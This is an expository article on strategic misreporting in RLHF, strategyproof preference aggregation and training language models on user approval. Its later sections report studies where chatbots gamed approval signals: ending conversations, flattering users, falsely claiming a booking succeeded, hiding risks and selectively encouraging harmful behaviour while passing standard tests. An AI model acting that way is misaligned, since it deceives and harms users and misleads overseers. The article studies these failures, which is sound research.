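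$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i^{\text{true}}, D_{-i}))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i^{\text{false}}, D_{-i}))\big]$$

for every labeler, every false vector and every set of answers from the others. In other words, honesty is always at least as good as lying.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a small example to show that existing methods fail this test. In a travel version of the example, two people share an assistant that must choose one kind of trip for both. Traveller 1 cares only about saving time, and traveller 2 cares only about comfort. The table gives values in dollars.

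| | Trip A, (0.5, 0.5) | Trip B, (0.75, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller 1, true weights (1, 0) | 500 | 750 |
| Traveller 2, true weights (0, 1) | 500 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1,000 | 750 |
| Traveller 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 750 |
| Total after the lie | 500 | 750 |

If both travellers are honest, the assistant picks trip A. If traveller 1 pretends to dislike comfort, the assistant picks trip B, which raises traveller 1's return from 1/2 to 3/4 (500 to 750 dollars) and leaves traveller 2 with nothing.

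One liar can do much more damage in a large group. Suppose most labelers care mildly about one feature, and the liar claims to care intensely about another that hardly matters to anyone. If the claimed weight is as large as everyone else's weights combined, the algorithm may choose an option that is almost worthless to the whole group and benefits even the liar only slightly. This worst case requires the honest labelers to have weak preferences, because the model limits how large a weight anyone can claim.

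### What honesty costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof algorithm can do badly even when everyone is honest. In the worst case, it achieves only $1/k$ of the best possible average value. If the best policy gives an average value of 1, the loss is at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. With three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't randomise must either always follow the same voter or never choose more than two of the options. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite worth 1 to them, share a second choice worth 0.99, and value everything else at almost nothing. Picking the shared second choice gives an average value of 0.99, while following one labeler gives about 0.1. But the algorithm can't safely pick the shared second choice, because labelers could then gain by pretending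 to dislike it.

An algorithm that randomises can sometimes do better than $1/k$. With a hundred labelers and five options, an algorithm that ignored the answers and chose uniformly at random would be strategyproof. If no option has negative value, it would achieve at least a fifth of the best average, compared with a hundredth for $1/k$. The proof for randomised algorithms uses more options than labelers, which is realistic for a language model because it can give a huge number of responses.

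### Taking the median

To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the AI system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

1. It estimates each labeler's weights from their own comparisons. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed answers most likely.)
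2. It draws a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights behind that labeler's answers.
3. It takes the median of the labelers' weights separately for each feature. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. It picks the policy with the best guaranteed value, assuming the least favourable median in that set.

Suppose three people's weights on comfort are −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The average is positive, so an algorithm that used it would provide more comfort. The first person could make the average negative by claiming a weight of −1, but the median would still be 0.2. A false report can move the median only if it falls on the other side of the median from the person's true weight, and that would move the median away from what the person wants.

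Estimation errors weaken this protection slightly. Someone with a small positive weight may exaggerate it so that an error doesn't make it look negative. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for how informative the comparisons are, a labeler can gain at most order $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, and the policy falls short of the best average by at most order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

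With ten features and a hundred labelers, the first term is 0.32. For the second term to be as small, each labeler would have to make a million comparisons. The bound on the gain from lying falls faster, reaching 0.1 after each labeler has made a thousand comparisons. However, those comparisons must be informative about every policy that a lie could bring about, not just the best one.

The first term also requires the median weight in the population to equal the average. If 70% of people have a weight of 0.1 on comfort and 30% have −0.9, the average is −0.2, but the median stays at 0.1 however many labelers take part. The assumption that features are independent is also restrictive, and the two trips in the table don't satisfy it because choosing the faster one means giving up comfort.

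### Recording only which option people prefer

Another way to prevent exaggeration is to ignore how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that settling each question by a separate vote between two options is strategyproof. Picking one person at random for each question and following their choice is also strategyproof. In the travel example, this means tossing a coin between trips A and B. Traveller 1 gets 625 dollars on average and traveller 2 gets 250, for a total of 875. That is less than the 1,000 they could get if both reported honestly, but neither can gain by lying.

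The method can do badly when a few people care a lot. If 99 people would each gain a dollar from a choice that costs one person 1,000 dollars, following a random person leads to that choice 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the total benefit can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. They found only limited losses in four sets of real human choices, including 2,387 people's judgements of language model responses. Those tests measured how much benefit is lost by protecting against lying, but they didn't measure how often people lie.

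They also show that ordinary RLHF can offer the same protection. If the training questions match those asked later, and labelers always choose the option they prefer, the trained model gives each answer about as often as a randomly chosen labeler would. Exaggeration then has no effect because everyone's answers are already as consistent as possible. The result doesn't cover a model that always gives the highest-scoring response.

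*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scores learned in RLHF behave like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three people rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven. If the two who prefer B falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's wins fall to six and B comes first.

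Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026, *Leaderboard Hacking*) added strategic votes to a data set of over 100,000 real public votes comparing chatbots. With at most about one added vote for every ten real ones, they could raise a chatbot by up to 20 places in the ranking, and 23 of the 55 chatbots could rise more than ten places. The experiment doesn't show how many people actually cast false votes.

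Companies train models on feedback that they can't fully check. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a scoring model trained on whether users of the Meta AI chatbot gave a response a "Love" reaction. The training data had no major filtering. A single user has little influence on such a model, so an organised group has a stronger motive to lie.

### Answering in order to teach

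People may also give answers that aren't literally true because they want to help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot, even if that means choosing a slightly worse action now.

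In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$.

- **The person makes what they value most.** Two staples are worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
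- **The person teaches.** One item of each kind is worth only 1. The robot concludes that the person likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

Teaching costs the person 0.02 and gains them 4.1. It pays whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

The robot chose well, but it still drew a false conclusion. Someone who was maximising the value of their own two items would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. A robot that takes the demonstration literally therefore shrinks its knowledge set to that single point and discards the true value, just as it would after a misclick. If $\theta$ were 0.45 and the robot later had to choose between 100 paperclips and 95 staples, it would make the paperclips without asking first, even though they are worth 45 and the staples are worth 52.25. A robot that allowed for the possibility that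 the person was teaching it would keep the whole range from 0.446 to 0.554, and could therefore detect that it might need to ask.

But assuming that people are teaching is also risky. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that sees someone walk on a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If both are allowed, someone who isn't teaching chooses at random, while a teacher walks on the grass to show that it is fine. If the robot initially thinks that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third after seeing the person use the pavement. A robot that assumes teaching puts it at zero, which is wrong if grass is allowed and the person just happened to choose the pavement.

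Milli and Dragan prove that, when a person and a robot want the same thing, a robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person does at least as well as one that makes the opposite mistake. By definition, teaching a robot that takes people literally works at least as well as acting literally. That robot is also the best partner for a literal person, so switching to one that assumes people are teaching can't help. In data from 60 participants, the literal robot did at least as well as the other one even with people who were trying to teach, partly because many of them didn't teach in the way the model predicted.

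This doesn't justify the exact cut in the paperclip example. Milli and Dragan's literal robot models people as sometimes acting suboptimally, so it keeps some probability on other explanations. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot likewise learned best when it modeled its teacher as neither perfect nor random.

People's answers can also depend on what they believe about the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. For example, if two people both want a robot to arrive safely, the one who trusts its skill may prefer a fast route past a steep drop, while the one who doubts its skill may prefer a slower route that avoids the drop.

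### Which pricing defences work with human raters

Most pricing defences work because buyers lose a lot by falsely refusing an offer. A paid rater who marks the worse of two responses as better loses nothing, so even a small or distant benefit makes lying worthwhile. Raters may also be very patient, since someone with a political aim wants to influence the finished model and doesn't mind waiting.

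| Defence | Patience | Identity | Repeated contact | Use with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a refused price | Must be limited | People can't return under new names | Many rounds with each person | Only if a refusal costs the person something |
| Learning first and setting prices later | Must be limited | Not needed | A long series of rounds | Little, because raters want to influence the finished model |
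| Using only other people's answers | Can be unlimited | Nobody can answer under several names | Not needed | Fees and rationing, but not a shared model |
| Rare secret updates with random prices | Must have a known limit | Not needed | Allowed | Only if some answers take effect at once |

Using other people's answers would work well for an assistant whose provider charges a fee, but it can't protect a shared model from misreporting, because everyone who answers also receives the result.

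Huh and Kandasamy's method works without tracking which answers come from the same person, so it suits anonymous users. But the more patient people are, the fewer answers the learner can use. The method also relies on random prices to make lying costly. A chat service could similarly discourage lying by showing two responses and continuing the conversation with the one the user picks. A user who picked the worse response to influence training would then have to work with it, but a paid rater with no use for the conversation would lose nothing.

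When raters are paid, a designer can instead use the payment to encourage truthful answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that do this even when nobody can check the answers directly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that research on rater incentives usually assumes contracted professionals, not unvetted users. Another approach, which Kleine Buening and colleagues attribute to Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan, is to give more weight over time to labelers who prove accurate. This works only if the learner can recognise returning labelers.

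The algorithms that tolerate a limited number of false answers need no assumptions about people's patience, identity or motives, but their guarantees are weak unless false answers are rare.

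## Training on approval and where approval departs from value

A system trained on approval may not learn what people value, even if everyone answers honestly. The pricing theorems assume that a yes reveals value. That assumption is much less certain for the thumbs and heart reactions that companies now use to train language models.

### Fitting a classifier to reactions

The simplest method predicts approval first and then trains the model to earn it. Meta's researchers built the scoring model in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* this way. They labelled each of a million chatbot replies $s = 1$ if it had received a heart and $s = 0$ if not, and fitted a classifier $q(x, y)$, the predicted chance that reply $y$ to conversation $x$ gets a heart, by minimising the average of

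$$-\big[s \log q(x,y) + (1-s)\log(1 - q(x,y))\big].$$

Reinforcement learning then made the chatbot more likely to give replies with a high $q$, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers added examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. A label of 0 usually means nobody clicked, whereas a no in the pricing model is a real refusal.

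The classifier predicted approval well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Training hard on that score raised the rate of hearts by 28%, but helpfulness fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart as they leave, so the chatbot had learned to end conversations.

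*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in Meta's character chatbots. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version higher than its rival in 70.7% of comparisons, yet people used that version less in the live test. The team now uses its thumbs-up classifier only to help rank candidate replies for the training data, because direct reinforcement learning exploits the classifier's biases.

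### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) skips the classifier and trains the language model directly on yes or no labels. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the model gives reply $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ the same probability before this training. The method measures how far training has promoted a reply by

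$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the replies the model now gives, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. Each labelled reply then has the value

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{after a yes}, \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{after a no}, \end{cases}$$

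where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of $\lambda - v$, with $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ as the label requires. These two weights let a designer compensate for having many more noes than yeses, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off.

An approved reply therefore scores well only if the model has promoted it by more than it promotes its typical reply. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so the algorithm estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the reply to a different prompt. Leaving $z_0$ out lowered scores by 4.0 points on a mathematics test and 3.6 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

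This reference point, $z_0$, serves a different purpose from the threshold in the pricing model. A seller knows which price the buyer accepted, but $z_0$ comes from the model's own behaviour, and nobody knows how good a reply had to be for the person to approve it.

The method tolerates some wrong clicks. A label has the most influence when $r$ is close to $z_0$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 50 between them, its influence is less than 3% of the maximum. A thumbs-up on a reply that the model has learned to avoid therefore has almost no effect on training, even if the thumbs-up was right.

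Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the method matched or beat direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test on the mathematics problems, it scored 53.5% and direct preference optimization scored 40.0%. But they made most of their yes and no labels by splitting comparisons into a better and a worse reply, so these tests show that the algorithm can use binary labels but don't show whether users' clicks are good labels. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the same loss to train models that write code.

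### Features the learner does not have

The pricing model assumes that the learner knows which features matter and that value is linear in them. Missing features are a more serious problem than linearity, which is less restrictive than it looks. A designer can add a feature such as "comfort on overnight trips" and keep the value linear in the longer list. In the heart transplant survey, six fixed weights predicted people's choices slightly better than language models did.

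Suppose the traveller also cares about carbon emissions, which the assistant doesn't record. The true weights are 0.6 on hours, 0.3 on comfort and −0.5 on emissions. On every trip so far, saving time has meant flying, and each unit of time saved has added 0.8 units of emissions. Weights of 0.2 on hours and 0.3 on comfort therefore fit the traveller's answers perfectly, since $0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. When a new train line saves eight hours with no extra emissions, the trip is worth 480 dollars to the traveller, but the assistant estimates 160. It asks for 160 and the traveller says yes, which doesn't reveal the mistake.

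If emissions and speed did not always vary together, no pair of weights would fit all the answers. A learner that makes exact cuts at the midpoint wouldn't detect this, just as it doesn't detect a mistaken no. It needs a separate measure of how well its best pair of weights fits the answers.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built one for a robot arm. Their robot assumes that a person chooses a movement $u$ with probability proportional to

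$$e^{-c\,\cdot\,\text{cost}_\theta(u)},$$

and infers $c$ together with $\theta$. A high $c$ means that the movement makes good sense under those weights. If $c$ is low for every $\theta$, the robot concludes that it doesn't understand what the person wants.

Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When they steered it away from a laptop, which was one of the robot's features, the robot had high confidence in the right weights for ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of its features, confidence was low for every $\theta$. But from a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. From those movements, the robot inferred with high confidence that the people cared about the laptop, much as the assistant misread the traveller who cared about emissions.

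In another study, twelve new participants pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. When they were correcting something outside the robot's features, a robot that estimated $c$ ended up closer to the desired movement than one that took every push at face value ($p = 0.001$). When the corrections involved features the robot had, the two did not differ significantly. Estimating $c$ only kept the robot from learning the wrong things about its existing features, and did not teach it the missing one.

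Bobu and colleagues also point out that low confidence can mean either that a feature is missing or that the person behaves erratically. The more flexible the model, the more likely it is that some wrong explanation fits the data. A neural network that scores replies is far more flexible than a robot's model with three features, so this check would need much more varied data to work on one.

### What a click costs

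If a traveller pays 500 dollars for a trip, that is good evidence that the trip is worth at least that much to them. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. The method works best when the person bears the full cost of saying yes and has a real alternative.

Users give up nothing when they click thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found that users often don't react when a chatbot asks a clarifying question but do react to the final answer, so a classifier trained on these reactions learns to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, which leads the classifier to reward flattery. A thumbs-down may be more reliable, because in OpenAI's experience it usually means something went wrong.

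OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks a larger role by adding a reward signal based on them. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

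OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user data. That data wasn't an independent check, because it measured approval, which the training had also rewarded.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed remains unknown.

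### Approving something without seeing it

People's own judgement is usually the best evidence available on matters of taste, such as how much the traveller dislikes a night on a coach, and on results they experience before they answer. It is much weaker evidence when they have to answer before the important facts are known.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied such a case with simulated users. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. In one setting the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to news of the error, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second language model remove harmful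 conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

People can also misjudge a reply that they can read in full. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic model rated its replies 9% higher in quality than those who got a more critical model rated theirs. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The study measured intentions, not what people did afterwards. Still, for anyone who values the relationship more than winning the argument, the sycophantic model gave worse advice and got higher ratings.

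Approval doesn't always reward deception, though. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write messages that simulated audiences would choose over a rival's. In a follow-up, human readers preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of descriptions that misrepresented the product had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, too little to explain that preference. For social media posts, the most harmful training method raised the share containing disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79% in one model but lowered it from 7.78% to 5.53% in the other.

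### Changing the person's answers

The pricing model assumes that asking a question never changes what something is worth to the person. This is probably true of asking 500 dollars for a trip. But it would be a mistake to rule out all influence, because a traveller who learns from the assistant that the night train has proper beds may rightly start to value it more. Training on approval rewards any influence that leads to a yes, whether or not it helps the person.

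In another setting from Williams and colleagues, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Those who did it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit this setting is unrealistic, because it assumes everyone would enjoy the result.

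The experiment on therapy conversations makes a much weaker assumption, that only 2% of the simulated users reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from information about their character, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Safety examples didn't remove the behaviour even when they made up 75% of the training data. The experiments can't show how common such users are, but they show that a system can have good average approval and normal results on standard tests while harming a small group.

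The pricing results for drifting values measure regret against θ as it stands in each round, so they don't solve this problem. If the assistant persuaded the traveller that a step up in comfort was worth 900 dollars instead of 300, and then asked for 900, the regret would be zero.

### Whether values fit into a single score

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues, more basically, that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a preference doesn't preserve the reasons behind it. Some values may also have no common measure, which a reward function can't represent because it gives every outcome a number and so makes any two outcomes comparable.

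For example, a traveller may be unable to choose between visiting a sick aunt and going on a long-planned hike. If the two were exactly equal in value, a 20-dollar discount on the hike would be enough to decide it. It probably wouldn't be, which suggests that the traveller has no exchange rate between them. An assistant that demanded an answer would still get one, but it would record an exchange rate the traveller had made up on the spot.

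Tan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, even when the user would click on something else. This would rule out flattery that users like, but someone has to decide what a good assistant does, and people will disagree about that too.

Tan and colleagues still think reward learning from approval is suitable for narrow tasks and contexts where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Most travellers will trade legroom against money, so a few dozen answers about seats could be very useful, but they shouldn't decide whether someone visits their aunt. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from a general chatbot mixes both kinds of question. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs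 widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can score well by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply.

### Low regret against approval, high loss against values

Let $a_t$ be the highest threshold the person would approve in round $t$, and $v_t$ what the outcome is really worth by their own values. Learning from approval can bring $p_t$ close to $a_t$, but the distance that matters to the person is the one to $v_t$. By the triangle inequality,

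$$\sum_{t=1}^T |v_t - p_t| \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^T |v_t - a_t| \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^T |a_t - p_t|.$$

The last sum is the regret against approval. If $a_t$ is linear in ten known features, the algorithm of Cosson and colleagues keeps it below 38 on average, or 38,000 dollars in the travel example. Suppose approval differs from value by 100 dollars per trip. After a thousand trips the traveller's loss is at least 62,000 dollars, and after a million it is at least 99.96 million, almost the full 100 dollars a trip. By the same inequality, the loss can't exceed the total gap by more than 38,000 dollars. Approval is therefore a good guide where the gap is small, as it may be for airline seats.

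A language model can widen the gap between approval and value. In the pricing model someone else chooses the items, but a language model writes its own proposals, and training favours those that people approve. Suppose an assistant drafts a hundred itineraries. For 99 of them, the highest price the traveller would approve equals the itinerary's value, and the best of these is worth 600 dollars. The last one has a risky connection that the traveller won't notice, so they would approve it at up to 700 dollars although it is worth only 200. An assistant that predicts approval perfectly will choose that itinerary, and collecting more approvals of the same kind won't change its choice.
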